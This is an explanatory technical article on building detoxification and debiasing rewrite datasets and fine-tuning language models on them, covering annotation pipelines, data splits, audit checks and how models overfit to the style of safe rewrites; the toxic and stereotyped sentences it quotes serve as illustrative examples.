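# Fine-tuning language models on detoxification rewrites, and how they overfit to style

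## What rewrite datasets are and what training on them is meant to achieve

A detoxification rewrite dataset pairs each toxic or biased text with a safe version of the same message. Researchers use these pairs to train language models. In one pair, the unsafe text is "Millennials are too sensitive and don't understand real work" and the safe text is "There is a perception that millennials have different work ethics." It comes from a collection of 20,000 news and social media texts that Raza, Bamgbose and colleagues assembled to train their model, SR_LLM, described in *Developing Safe and Responsible Large Language Model* (2024).

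The two sentences form a rewrite pair. The second is the safe rewrite, and the rewriting task is to produce it from the first. A safe rewrite should remove the harm and keep what the writer was trying to say, which researchers call meaning preservation. The millennials pair only partly achieves this. The claim that a generation is oversensitive and ignorant of real work becomes a statement that somebody perceives a difference in work ethics, with no mention of oversensitivity. In another pair from the same dataset, "Women are not as good in STEM fields as men" becomes "People of all genders can excel in STEM fields", which is closer to a rebuttal than a paraphrase.

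### Toxicity, bias and stereotypes

Annotators labelled the millennials sentence as biased but not toxic, which are different faults. Toxicity is mostly about how something is said. A widely used definition from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, describes a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion (reported in Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*).

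*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark of model behaviour, defines social bias as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice". Under this definition, bias is a pattern in what a model writes about different groups, and it may not be visible in any single sentence. *StereoDetect* (2025) defines bias as any prejudice or discrimination towards a person or a group, which suits single sentences better. It defines a stereotype as an overgeneralisation about a social group that a society widely endorses.

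A polite sentence can therefore be biased. "Asians are good at math" is a compliment, but it is also a stereotype. It appears in *StereoSet* (2020), a dataset for measuring stereotypes in language models, where a sentiment classifier put 59% of the stereotypes in its positive class (which also included neutral sentences). The reverse occurs in *ParaDetox* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022), the first large detoxification dataset, which was collected from crowd workers. It includes a Reddit comment that praises a ham sandwich as "the good sh*t", which a worker paraphrased as "Dude ham sandwich is good." The original comment is crude but doesn't seem to wrong any social group.

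Researchers do not use these words consistently. Raza and colleagues define bias broadly enough to include toxicity and hate, although their own dataset labels bias and toxicity separately. *CEB* (2024), a fairness benchmark, reserves "toxicity" for offensive language that attacks particular social groups, so the sandwich comment would not count as toxic. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) instead restricts toxicity to vulgar or profane language and excludes deep insults and hate towards groups. A model trained on its pairs could become very good at removing swearwords and still leave the sentence about millennials unchanged. Two studies that both report successful detoxification may therefore have removed different kinds of content.

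### Fine-tuning and held-out data

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when its developer trains it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. That text contains plenty of abuse and prejudice, which the model also learns to reproduce. Fine-tuning further adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, through a much shorter round of training on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. Raza and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama that Meta had already trained to follow instructions and avoid unsafe answers, so they were adding to existing safety training.

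Researchers check whether a model has learned anything beyond its training examples by testing it on held-out data, which they set aside before training. Raza and colleagues split their records into 13,999 for training, 1,999 for development (choosing settings) and 4,001 for the final test. All three parts came from the same source and the same team of twenty annotators. This is standard practice, but it limits what a good test score can show about safety.

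### The usual instruments: Perspective API and ToxiGen

Models produce too much text for people to read it all, so studies rely on toxicity classifiers, which are models that give a text a toxicity score. For most of the past decade the usual choice was Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. Its score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely a reader is to perceive the text as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

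Hartmann and colleagues argue that the tool was never fit for the way it came to be used, and several of their complaints apply directly to rewriting. The score is uncalibrated, so 0.7 does not mean that seven readers in ten would object. Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. The service also read only the first 501 characters of any input, which is less than a typical text in the SR_LLM dataset, where texts run from 100 to 500 words.

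The classifier's dependence on surface features is a more serious problem here. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues report that the tool also systematically misses implicit hate, which relies on background knowledge and needs no offensive words. A model can therefore earn an excellent score by removing swearing while leaving the prejudice in place.

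*ToxiGen* is a dataset designed around that weakness. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, roughly half of them toxic and half benign. They showed GPT-3 a handful of example sentences about a group and collected the similar sentence it produced. The benign examples came from blogs and news articles, and the toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. For about 14,000 of the statements, they also used a toxicity classifier during generation. At each word, they gave equal weight to GPT-3's probabilities and the classifier's, which steered the text towards statements the classifier gets wrong.

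The resulting hateful text mostly sounds calm, and 98.2% of ToxiGen statements contain no slurs or swearwords. One describes a group as "bred to be good at sports and entertainment" and little else. The benign half is hard for classifiers for the opposite reason, because sentences such as "racism is wrong, sexism is wrong" mention sensitive subjects but are harmless. Human annotators agreed that 94.5% of the toxic examples they checked were hate speech, so the labels are fairly sound, at least in that sample.

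### Two aims

Studies of rewrite data use ToxiGen in two ways, which correspond to two aims of training. Some give a model a ToxiGen statement and ask for a safe version, while others have the model continue ToxiGen text.

The first aim is to train a model that rewrites text on request. *Text Detoxification with Parallel Data*, the project page for ParaDetox, proposes several uses for such a model: cleaning scraped text before it is used for training, softening a user's message before others see it, and rewriting a chatbot's replies before the user sees them. The last use makes the replies milder without changing the chatbot itself.

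The second aim is to make the model's own writing less harmful in open-ended generation, where it answers a question or continues a passage rather than rewriting a given text. Allam's *BiasDPO* uses prompts that each have a biased and an unbiased completion, and trains the model to favour the unbiased one. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) takes a less direct approach. It rewrites a corpus of hate speech into detoxified text, fine-tunes models on the result, and tests them on ToxiGen, including on statements about disability, a category left out of the training data.

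The two aims are easy to confuse. Raza and colleagues open with an example in which ChatGPT and Copilot, asked to describe a successful CEO, on average described a man. That is a failure of open-ended generation, since the request contains nothing unsafe to rewrite. But they train their model to reframe users' posts, and their toxicity tests compare unsafe texts with the model's rewrites. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) treats rewriting and prompt continuation as separate tasks with their own datasets.

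The reason to keep them apart lies in what the training changes. Fine-tuning on rewrite pairs raises one kind of probability,

*p*(safe rewrite | instruction to rewrite, unsafe text),

where the bar means "given". When somebody asks for a description of a CEO, the relevant quantity is *p*(answer | question), and no example in the training data refers to it. The same weights produce both, so an improvement in one may well spill over into the other. But a model could also fit every training pair by softening text whenever an instruction asks for it and otherwise writing as before.

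Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, give evidence that a model can recognize and repair toxic text and still produce it. They first asked several models to classify ToxiGen statements as toxic or benign. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with the usual safety training, caught every toxic statement and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the benign ones. When they prompted it to revise its own toxic passages, at most 0.01% of the revisions counted as toxic, meaning a Perspective score above 0.5. But when they gave it 4,000 ToxiGen prompts to continue, 39.5% of its continuations were toxic. For three other models with similar safety training, the rate was between 33.7% and 38.3%.

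Those rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because ToxiGen prompts push a model towards hateful text; Zhang and colleagues call the exercise a stress test. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could recognise and repair toxic text but still produced it in its own continuations, so a high score on the rewriting task cannot replace a measurement of open-ended generation. None of the four models had yet been trained on rewrite pairs, so the result doesn't show whether such training would help.

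### Two kinds of overfitting

A model overfits when it does well on data like its training set and worse on data that differs from it. Ordinarily the difference is small and held-out data reveals it. As training goes on, error on the training data keeps falling, while error on held-out data stops falling and begins to rise, because the model has started to memorise specific training examples. The usual remedy is to stop training sooner. Raza and colleagues trained their main version of SR_LLM for a single epoch, one pass through the data, after finding that training for up to five epochs led to overfitting. When asked to neutralise the claim that successful tech entrepreneurs are usually young men, a five-epoch version put the Spanish phrases "hombres jóvenes" and "habilidad natural" into an English sentence.

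Overfitting to style is harder to notice, because held-out scores can stay high throughout. The model learns the tone, phrasing or format of the safe rewrites and becomes no safer where those are absent. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains the general mechanism with a toy example, in which a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the two differ in shape, size and position, so any of these would give the right answer. A standard network learned position, which is a shortcut, meaning a feature that works on the training data but fails in general. Test pictures from the same source cannot reveal this, since position gives the right answer there too, but pictures that place the objects differently do.

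Safe rewrites offer similar shortcuts. If many of them open with a phrase such as "There is a perception that", a model could learn to put that phrase in front of any stereotype and change little else. Its output would resemble the held-out rewrites, which come from the same annotators and use the same phrases, and a classifier that responds mainly to rude words would give it a low toxicity score. Stopping training earlier might not help, because the model may learn the phrase early.

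The SR_LLM outputs show a faint trace of such a formula. Two versions trained for five epochs both began their rewrite of the entrepreneur claim by stating that such people "are often perceived as" young men, in English or in Spanish. Both then disputed the stereotype, which a model that had learned only the opening would not have done, but a single prompt is very weak evidence. Distinguishing a model that has learned only the opening from one that has also learned to dispute the stereotype requires test material that differs from the training pairs in tone, format or task.

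### How the datasets developed

The earliest forerunner, *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019), gathered 180,000 pairs of biased and neutral sentences from the edits Wikipedia contributors make to keep articles impartial. In 2022, Logacheva and colleagues released the first parallel corpora for detoxification, the larger of which has crowd workers' paraphrases of more than 12,000 toxic sentences. By the end of 2024, Dementieva and colleagues had extended the collection to nine languages. Datasets aimed at bias also appeared that year, among them those of Raza and colleagues and of Allam, as did *DetoxLLM* (2024), whose training pairs came from ChatGPT. In 2025, language models were used to write more of the data. Nine open models produced the German, Spanish, French and Russian pairs in *SynthDetoxM* (2025), and *LLM in the Loop* (2025) replaced crowd workers with a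 language model to build pairs from hate speech. Results were mixed. *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) found that models writing the toxic half of a pair repeat the same few insults, and that detoxifiers trained entirely on synthetic pairs do significantly worse than those trained on human ones. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues removed human annotators altogether, using a single model that writes toxic text, flags it, rewrites it and trains on the resulting pairs.

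## Collecting and checking the pairs

A model fine-tuned on rewrite pairs learns whatever the safe rewrites have in common, including habits nobody meant to teach. Those habits come from ordinary decisions about which texts to collect, how to word the instructions, who writes the safe versions, how to check them, and how to split the pairs into training and test data.

### Choosing the source texts

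The toxic sentences in ParaDetox came from three existing collections: comments released by Jigsaw, Reddit posts and tweets. Logacheva and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on about a million Jigsaw comments and kept only sentences that it rated as toxic with a confidence above 0.8. They also limited sentences to 5–20 tokens (words or pieces of words) so that they would be easy to read and rewrite. If a classifier responds mainly to rude words, it is more likely to select swearing than calmly worded prejudice. The selection also excludes harmless inputs, so a model trained on ParaDetox gets no examples of text that it should leave unchanged.

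*SynthDetoxM* starts with German, Spanish, French and Russian texts that human annotators had marked as toxic. It uses Perspective API to locate the toxic phrases and drops sentences that contain none. The resulting pairs cover only explicit toxicity, which the paper lists as a limitation.

Raza and colleagues drew the SR_LLM texts from a collection of 3.7 million news and social media records. Nearly half of their 20,000 texts (9,640) are benign, so a model could in principle learn when to leave a text unchanged. But their definition of "unsafe" includes negative sentiment alongside bias, toxicity, stereotypes and harm. Annotators gave 9,028 texts a negative sentiment label and only 5,772 a bias label. A negative film review could count as unsafe under this definition, and a model trained on such pairs may learn to make texts more positive.

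*MBIAS* (Raza, Raval and Chatrath, 2024) uses 8,500 texts selected from the same 3.7 million records to train a related debiasing model. The two datasets may therefore share texts, which could inflate the scores of a model trained on one and tested on the other.

ParaDeHate, the hate speech dataset from *LLM in the Loop*, starts from 11,905 posts in four existing collections. The largest collection has labels from annotators in five regions, and the researchers used only the posts labeled hateful in all five. That makes the labels reliable, but it removes the disputed posts, where a model would most need practice deciding whether to intervene.

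### Instructions and examples

ParaDetox workers received a one-sentence instruction to rewrite a text so that it "does not sound offensive and its meaning stays the same", with no advice on how to edit. They mostly changed very little. Logacheva and colleagues counted 1.36 edits per sentence, and the average sentence length fell from 12.1 to 10.4 words.

However, workers also corrected capitals and punctuation, changed "dont" to "don't", and replaced slang with standard English. Some over-corrected by replacing harmless words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms. A model trained on such pairs could learn that safe text is well punctuated and avoids grim subjects.

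Logacheva and colleagues suspect that the paraphrases resemble "translationese", the slightly unnatural language of translated texts, and differ in vocabulary and syntax from polite sentences that people write from scratch. They did not test this, but raise it to argue that the corpus would be poorly suited to making text toxic. If they are right, a model trained to produce the safe rewrites will also learn their distinctive vocabulary and syntax.

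The SR_LLM instruction is much more specific about tone. The model has to present content "in a benign, unbiased, and positive manner" and "contribute positively to the conversation". The input in the accompanying example is a complaint that a film was terrible and a waste of time. The recommended output begins "I appreciate your feedback! It's okay to have different opinions about movies" and then offers other recommendations. The complaint was neither toxic nor biased, and although the task was to rewrite the reviewer's own words, the output reads like a customer service reply.

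In MBIAS, a handful of examples might have set the tone for thousands of pairs. GPT-4 wrote the first version of every safe text, and the prompts that Raza and colleagues published contain four demonstrations. In one, the claim that men are better leaders becomes "Leadership skills are not determined by gender. Anyone can be a great leader." In another, a claim about the rich becomes a statement that work ethic varies among individuals whatever their economic status. The other two, on young leaders and on young people's grasp of technology, follow the same pattern of denying that the trait depends on the group and then adding something general and agreeable.

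The finished rewrites sound similar. Raza and colleagues print five example pairs. In one, the claim that women lack the confidence to apply for senior jobs becomes "All genders show varied confidence in leadership roles." In another, the claim that physically disabled people need constant assistance becomes "Physical disabilities vary in independence needs." Two more follow the same pattern, and the fifth replaces a statement about migrants sending their earnings home with "Migrants contribute to economic diversity." Five pairs chosen as examples can't establish how common the pattern is among all 8,500, but anyone with the dataset could count how often it appears.

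A model can learn from a small number of such pairs. Logacheva and colleagues trained BART, a small text-to-text model, on 1,000 ParaDetox examples. The share of its outputs that their classifier labeled non-toxic rose from 1% to 83%, compared with 89% for the full dataset. A thousand pairs are presumably also enough to teach a model a turn of phrase.

### How crowd workers wrote ParaDetox

Logacheva and colleagues divided the work into three tasks on the crowdsourcing platform Yandex.Toloka. One group of workers paraphrased the toxic sentences. A second group compared each original with its paraphrase and judged whether the two meant the same. A third saw only the paraphrase and judged whether it contained offences or swearwords. Working without experts kept the process cheap and fast.

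The researchers banned paraphrasers who copied the input, wrote fewer than three tokens, more than doubled the original length, typed too many non-words, skipped ten pages in a row, or finished implausibly quickly. To catch non-words, they used a tokeniser, which breaks rare or misspelt words into pieces, and treated an answer as suspect if it had twice as many pieces as words.

Workers had to pass a training round and an exam before they could do the checking. Three to five workers labelled each example. An algorithm combined their answers, giving more weight to workers who usually agreed with the rest, and the researchers accepted only labels with confidence above 90%.

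The researchers paid two cents for a page of five paraphrasing tasks, but only for paraphrases that passed both the meaning check and the toxicity check. They also paid workers for answering that a sentence was impossible to rewrite, if at least one other worker agreed. This is sensible quality control, but it probably favours the least risky edit, which is often just to delete a swearword.

The researchers put 21,000 sentences through the pipeline, 7,000 from each collection, and gave each one to three workers. They ended up with 20,437 accepted paraphrases of 12,610 sentences, for a total of $811.55, or about seven cents per sentence. The success rate varied a great deal between collections:

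| Collection | Sentences with an accepted paraphrase | Share of the 7,000 | Edits that deleted or replaced a common swearword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 3,054 | 44% | 3% |
| Reddit | 4,947 | 71% | 28% |
| Twitter | 4,609 | 66% | 22% |

Jigsaw comments were the hardest to paraphrase, and very few of the workers' edits to them involved swearwords. Much of the offence seems to lie in what these comments claim. Logacheva and colleagues give the example "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?", where the content is itself an insult and any polite version would change the meaning. They preferred to leave such cases out. This protects the quality of the pairs but tilts the dataset towards sentences whose harm lies in their wording. A model fine-tuned on it therefore trains on many examples of changing words and far fewer of dealing with a hostile message.

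They also tried to avoid new writing by searching ParaNMT, a huge collection of machine-generated English paraphrases, for pairs in which one sentence was toxic and the other wasn't. Workers approved 1,393 of the 6,000 candidates they checked. Because most candidates failed, each usable pair cost about as much as a newly written one.

### Annotators and reviewers for the debiasing datasets

Bias is harder to remove than swearing. For SR_LLM, Raza and colleagues relied on 20 trained volunteers, a mix of students and experts in computer science, social science, psychology and statistics. The volunteers labelled each text for bias, toxicity, sentiment and harm, and wrote a safe version of the unsafe ones. They chose the final labels and safe versions by majority vote, and the experts resolved disputes. The process took about three months.

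To measure consistency, Raza and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often annotators agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the observed rate of agreement and *P*ₑ is the rate expected from chance. If annotators agree 80% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.6. The reported values range from 0.62 to 0.78, which conventionally counts as substantial agreement.

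These figures call for some caution because the appendix gives a kappa for bias of 0.62 in its table and 0.78 in the text below it, and its two values for harm also differ. The 0.78 for safe rewrites is also hard to interpret, because Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on categories and a rewrite is free text. It may measure whether annotators found a given rewrite acceptable. If so, it shows that they approved of the same sentences, which could be because they all learned one house style from the guidelines. The appendix also repeats the millennials pair with a longer rewrite, a higher harm rating and a label of toxic.

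For MBIAS, 12 volunteers compared each biased text side by side with GPT-4's proposed replacement, corrected any discrepancies they noticed, and voted where they disagreed. This is much quicker than writing 8,500 safe versions by hand. But a reviewer who sees a fluent, inoffensive sentence has little reason to change its tone, so the tone of the dataset is likely to be GPT-4's. Even after the review, a language model acting as judge flagged 17% of the safe versions as biased.

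### Replacing the human writers

*LLM in the Loop* used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for all three ParaDetox tasks: paraphrasing the original toxic sentences, checking whether the paraphrases kept the meaning, and checking whether they were still toxic. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of BART on the human version of ParaDetox and another on the model-written version, and compared the outputs.

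The copy trained on the model-written version was slightly better at removing toxicity than the copy trained on human paraphrases, with 98% of its outputs classed as non-toxic against 96%. It was also much more fluent. A grammar classifier accepted 91% of its sentences, against 71% for the other copy. But its outputs were less similar to the source texts, scoring 0.70 against 0.85. The similarity score compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence, and a score of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction.

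The researchers conclude that the quality is on par with human annotation. That is fair for toxicity, but the gap in similarity is large. By these measures, the prose is smoother but strays further from what the writer said, as one would expect if the model-written pairs teach a polished style more strongly than the human ones do.

After testing the method, the researchers applied it to their 11,905 hateful posts to create ParaDeHate. GPT-4o-mini refused to rewrite 4,103 of them. The researchers recovered 474 with a second prompt for "clear, empathetic, and inclusive speech" and dropped the rest, about 30% of the original posts. The dropped posts were probably among the most hateful. The final dataset has 8,276 pairs and cost $3.39. Each rewrite cost roughly a hundredth as much as in ParaDetox.

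The checks look weaker than those in the human pipeline. Subtracting the refusals from 11,905 and adding the 474 recovered posts gives exactly 8,276, so on these figures no rewrite failed the meaning or toxicity check. The crowd workers on ParaDetox, by contrast, rejected a large share of the paraphrases they saw. GPT-4o-mini checked its own rewrites, and when the researchers compared its judgements on the ParaDetox sentences with those of separate automatic tools, agreement beyond chance was 0.72 for toxicity but only 0.55 for meaning.

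One of the published pairs shows the kind of rewrite that can pass the checks. The original post says that Trump called the politician Maxine Waters "low iq", then adds a string of racist and sexist abuse. The safe version reports Trump's remark and notes that he "did not include additional negative descriptors". It replaces the abuse with a neutral observer's description of it, which is not toxic but is not something a person would write.

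*SynthDetoxM* used nine open models in place of one, and made their rewrites compete. The researchers gave each model ten example pairs in the relevant language. For German, Spanish and Russian, they took these from human-written pairs and ranked them with a formula:

score = 1 − [(1 − *t*ₓ) / (1 − *t*ᵧ)] × (1 − *s*)

In this formula, *t*ₓ is the toxicity of the original, *t*ᵧ is the toxicity of the rewrite, and *s* is the similarity between them. The score is highest when the original is very toxic, the rewrite is clean, and the two are similar. With an original at 0.9, a rewrite at 0.1 and a similarity of 0.8, the score is about 0.98. If the original is only mildly toxic, at 0.5, the score falls to 0.89. The examples therefore tend to be very toxic originals with an obvious fix. For French, which had no existing pairs, people rewrote ten randomly chosen sentences.

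The researchers used a classifier to remove refusals from the models' outputs and discarded rewrites that did not improve the toxicity score enough. They ranked the rest by non-toxicity multiplied by similarity and kept the best. Copying the input gives a low non-toxicity score and refusing gives a low similarity score, so either one lowers the product. This left 4,000 pairs in each of the four languages.

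Using several models should make the dataset's style more varied, though the same classifier and similarity measure were used to select every rewrite. Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, contributed the most accepted rewrites. It also tended to insert Chinese characters into sentences in European languages, and a model fine-tuned only on its rewrites could learn to do the same.

To compare the data with human work, the researchers trained a multilingual model separately on 400 synthetic pairs per language and on 400 human-written pairs per language. They scored its rewrites by multiplying measures of non-toxicity, similarity to the original, and resemblance to a human reference. Training on the synthetic pairs gave higher scores in all three languages tested, with 0.460 against 0.446 in German, 0.402 against 0.344 in Spanish, and 0.475 against 0.472 in Russian. Training on the full synthetic set raised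 the scores to between 0.470 and 0.546, still well below the 0.709 to 0.733 that human rewrites of the same test sentences received.

This is compatible with *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs*, which found that fully synthetic pairs produce worse detoxifiers. In that study, language models also wrote the toxic half, whereas the toxic sentences in SynthDetoxM came from real people and had varied insults and spelling, so models seem to write safe text adequately but toxic text poorly.

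### Implicit toxicity and translated pairs

Of the pipelines so far, only those behind the two debiasing datasets were designed for prejudice expressed politely. Wang, Chen and colleagues (*CausalDetox*, 2026) built ParaTox to fill this gap. They took sentences from ToxiGen and from Implicit Hate, a collection of indirect hate speech written by people, and had the open chatbot Vicuna-13B generate several rewrites of each one, some toxic and some not.

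Most datasets pair a carelessly written post with a careful writer's correction. In ParaTox, one model, Vicuna, wrote both halves, so spelling and punctuation should differ much less between them. A model fine-tuned on these pairs has fewer superficial cues to learn from and is more likely to respond to the prejudice itself. However, the pairs cover a narrower range of language, and Wang and colleagues warn that the rewrites may be less diverse than human ones and may carry over Vicuna's biases.

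The way they use the pairs makes the importance of matched halves very concrete. They look for a direction inside a model that separates toxic from non-toxic text, by averaging over *n* pairs:

*v* = (1/*n*) Σ [*z*(non-toxic) − *z*(toxic)]

Here *z* is the model's internal activity while it processes a sentence. Differences that vary from pair to pair tend to cancel out in the average, while consistent differences remain. If every safe version were also longer, or more formal, the direction *v* would contain length and formality along with safety. Fine-tuning is more complicated but has the same problem, because the pairs alone don't show which consistent difference matters.

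For languages with little data, researchers can also translate existing pairs from another language. In *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*, Alimova, Monogov and colleagues (2026) built a corpus for Tatar, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. They adapted a translation model to Russian and Tatar, then used it to translate both halves of existing Russian pairs. To remove bad translations, they measured the similarity between each Russian sentence and its Tatar version, and kept a pair only if both halves scored at least 0.7. That left 38,380 pairs, 31,218 for training and 7,162 for validation.

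The filter checks whether the translation is faithful, but not whether the Tatar insult is still insulting. A translation model could easily replace a vulgar word with a milder one and still pass at 0.7, and the pair would then show one harmless sentence rewritten as another. The Tatar text also keeps any habits of the Russian annotators and adds any from the translation model.

For testing, Alimova and colleagues added 701 pairs written by two native speakers and reviewed by a third, under instructions to change as little as possible. Many Tatar speakers type online with Russian letters because they lack a Tatar keyboard. When a toxic post used only Russian letters, the annotators wrote one safe version in those letters and another in correct Tatar spelling. A detoxifier can therefore match a reference without correcting the writer's spelling, whereas the ParaDetox workers often corrected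 spelling as they detoxified.

### Splitting the data

Once the pairs are ready, researchers set some aside for testing. The main danger is that near-copies end up in both the training and test sets. ParaDetox has up to three paraphrases of each toxic sentence. If a random split puts one paraphrase in training and another in the test set, the model has already seen the toxic sentence and one acceptable rewrite of it. Logacheva and colleagues report 11,939 training items and 671 test items, which add up to the number of distinct toxic sentences, so they appear to have kept all the paraphrases of a sentence together. They also checked the test pairs by hand.

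The model-written version of ParaDetox in *LLM in the Loop* has 19,726 pairs, more than the 12,610 distinct sentences in the original, so some toxic sentences must occur more than once. The researchers divided the pairs 80:10:10, and unless they kept repeats of a sentence in the same split, the test scores will be somewhat too high.

In SR_LLM, Raza and colleagues at one point describe a test set of about 6,000 texts, which is the size of their development and test sets together. If they did combine the two, they had already used some of the test texts to choose their training settings.

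### Auditing a dataset before training

A few hours with a script and a sample of pairs is enough to find most of the problems above before training. The following checks are worth running on any rewrite dataset.

1. Count the first three or four words of every safe rewrite, and do the same for the toxic originals. If a few openings such as "There is a perception that" or "People of all" cover a sizeable share of the safe half and almost none of the toxic half, a model can use them as a shortcut.

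2. Compare the length of the two halves, and then their punctuation, capitals and spelling. The safe sentences in ParaDetox are about 14% shorter than the toxic ones, which is modest, but a consistent difference in either direction is something that a model can learn. Measure this on the files themselves: the appendix on SR_LLM gives a median text length of 44 words, well below the stated minimum of 100.

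3. Find out how many of the inputs are harmless, and what share of those the writers left exactly as they were. ParaDetox has no harmless inputs by design. SR_LLM has 9,640, and their value depends on this share: if annotators polished the harmless texts too, the pairs teach over-correction.

4. Search for the same toxic sentence, or a close variant, in both the training and the test data. Then trace the datasets back to their origins. A model trained on ParaTox has already met material derived from ToxiGen, so ToxiGen is no longer an independent test for it, and the same goes for MBIAS and SR_LLM, which share a parent collection.

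5. Look at what the pipeline threw away. Crowd workers could not rewrite many of the Jigsaw comments, and GPT-4o-mini refused a third of the hateful posts at the first attempt. If the discarded texts are more hostile than the ones that remain, the dataset covers the easier part of the problem.

6. Read a hundred random pairs from start to finish and mark every safe version that the original writer could not have written. Replies to the writer, comments on the writer's attitude and descriptions of the insult all belong in this group. They tend to pass automatic toxicity checks, and a model that learns from them will answer people who asked it to rewrite.

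## Turning pairs into training

What a model learns from a rewrite pair depends on how researchers arrange it for training. They can use the toxic text as the input, use it as an example of what to avoid, or leave it out. They can treat the safe text as the answer to an instruction or as ordinary writing. Most studies use one of four arrangements.

| Training format | What comes before the target | What training changes | Aim it serves |
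|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised rewriting | An instruction to rewrite, then the toxic text | Raises the probability of the safe rewrite | Rewriting on request |
| Safe texts alone | Nothing, or a neutral opening | Raises the probability of the safe text | The model's own writing |
| DPO | Any prompt that both texts could follow | Raises the safe text relative to the toxic one | Either, depending on the prompt |
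| COUNT | The toxic text | Raises the safe rewrite and penalises copying the toxic text | Rewriting on request |

### Supervised fine-tuning on the rewriting task

SR_LLM and MBIAS both use supervised rewriting. In one MBIAS training example, printed by Raza and colleagues, the prompt calls the model "a text debiasing bot" and gives it a complaint about how dumb the school system is. The target reply says the system "could use some improvement" and that it is "concerning to see frequent criticisms of its effectiveness". This changes the writer's annoyance with the schools into concern about the criticism. Training cannot correct the change because it treats the target as the right answer.

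A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Supervised fine-tuning looks up the probability of each token in the target and adjusts the weights to raise it. The quantity it minimises is called the loss:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the prompt, including the toxic text, and *y*ₜ is the target's token at position *t*. The sum runs over all the tokens in the target.

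For example, if a model gives the four tokens of a target probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.9, their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.22, 1.39 and 0.11. The loss is the sum, 2.41, or an average of 0.60 per token. More than half of it comes from the third token, which has the lowest probability. If training doubled that token's probability to 0.5, the total would fall to 1.71.

The loss gives every token the same weight, whether it removes a prejudice or adds a comma. It also compares the model's output with a single target, so it doesn't reward an equally safe rewrite in different words. The model can reach a very low loss only by imitating the annotators' wording.

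### Why the model learns stock phrases early

Suppose that in a training set of 14,000 pairs, one safe rewrite in ten opens with "There is a perception that" (again, these numbers are invented). In a single epoch, the model trains on that phrase 1,400 times, and only once on a wording that suits just the sentence about millennials. Each update also averages over a batch of examples. The adjustments for the shared phrase point in much the same direction and add up, while those for details of individual pairs partly cancel out.

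The phrase is also easy to learn because it hardly depends on the input. If the model initially gives "perception" a probability of 0.001 after "There is a", that token contributes 6.9 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it contributes 0.1, and the model can reach that probability without using the toxic text. If the rest of the target mostly repeats the original claim, the model can predict much of it by copying. It can therefore make much of the possible reduction in loss before it learns which claims are unfair.

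Some target rewrites depend even less on the input. Raza and colleagues give the example of rewriting "This group is always lazy" as "Such generalizations are harmful." The same reply would suit many other stereotypes. A model that learned it as a stock answer would still have to recognise stereotypes, because harmless inputs such as "I enjoy painting" should stay unchanged. But it would not have to work out what was wrong with a particular claim or keep any of its meaning.

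This argument is based on the form of the loss, not on measurements of SR_LLM. Researchers could easily check it during training by recording the loss on the first five tokens of each target separately from the loss on the rest. If the loss on the openings falls sharply while the loss on the rest barely changes, the model is learning the opening phrase first.

### Training on the safe texts alone

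The simplest alternative is to discard the toxic half and train on the safe half as ordinary text. The loss is the same, except that *x* is empty or a neutral opening. *Breaking mBad!* (Beniwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this with 300 neutral sentences in each of seven languages, and *Detoxification for LLM* does something similar with its rewritten corpus.

This format targets the model's own writing, since the data contains no instruction to rewrite. However, it leaves out the toxic text that the safe text replaced. Toxic text becomes less likely only because probabilities must add up to one, so raising some lowers others. With the safe half of ParaDetox, nothing in the data would indicate that the absence of swearwords mattered more than the tidy punctuation.

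### Direct preference optimization

DPO uses both halves of the pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a separate reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

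Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this penalised problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Read in reverse, the equation gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

reward = β log [*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*₀(*y* | *x*)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

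*p* is the model in training, and *p*₀ is a frozen copy of the original, called the reference model. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The last term is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. The language model's own probabilities then supply the reward, so a separate reward model is unnecessary.

Writing *r* for the log-ratio, log [*p* / *p*₀], the loss for one pair is:

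*L* = −log σ(β [*r*(safe) − *r*(toxic)])

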